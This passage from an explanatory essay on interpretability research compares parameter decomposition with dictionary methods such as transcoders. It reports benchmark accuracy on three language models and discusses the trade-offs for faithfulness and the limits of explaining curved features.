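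It is also uncertain whether parameter decomposition works on larger models. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested it on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. Given five examples, a language model had to pick out the only one that did not activate a subcomponent. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

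| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues' method trains a dictionary and a decomposition together. Each subcomponent switches on when its matching latent is active, and the subcomponents have to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than that of the whole model. When the researchers deleted subcomponents from Qwen's weights to change one chosen feature, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as the effect of random deletions. The ratio for the older method was 0.9, but the researchers ran that method themselves, on single matrices rather than a whole model, so different settings might have given it better results.

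In this method, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because including it had mixed or harmful effects. That requirement was the main protection against lookup tables, so they gained scale and readability partly by giving up a check on faithfulness.

### How much better dictionaries could absorb

Defenders of dictionaries can accept most of these findings and treat them as reasons to improve the tool. Olah separates two complaints, that a dictionary describes the wrong mechanism and that it describes the right one in too many pieces. Curved features mostly raise the second complaint, since an explanation that accurately reproduces a curve with ten latents is longer than necessary but not false. Olah had also argued in 2024 that most interpretability methods would need little change for curved features, as long as features still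 add together and a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one.

Several of the remedies are changes to dictionaries. Crosscoders can represent features that span layers, couplings between latents can reveal curves, and a Jacobian penalty can discourage false mechanisms. Parameter decomposition may not be a true rival to dictionaries either, since Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of it, in which the same direction switches a component on and is read by it. Their results suggest that decomposing the weights works better with a dictionary alongside.

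The reply is more convincing for shape than for mechanism. When latents cover a curve, their activity contains evidence of it, so researchers can regroup them later, although current methods do this unreliably. When a transcoder has learned the wrong mechanism, its activity on ordinary text may contain no evidence of the error. Olah has shown that the Jacobian penalty corrects the mechanism in one toy network, where the right answer was known in advance. In a language model, researchers would have to find the error by changing activations and comparing the effects with the transcoder's predictions.
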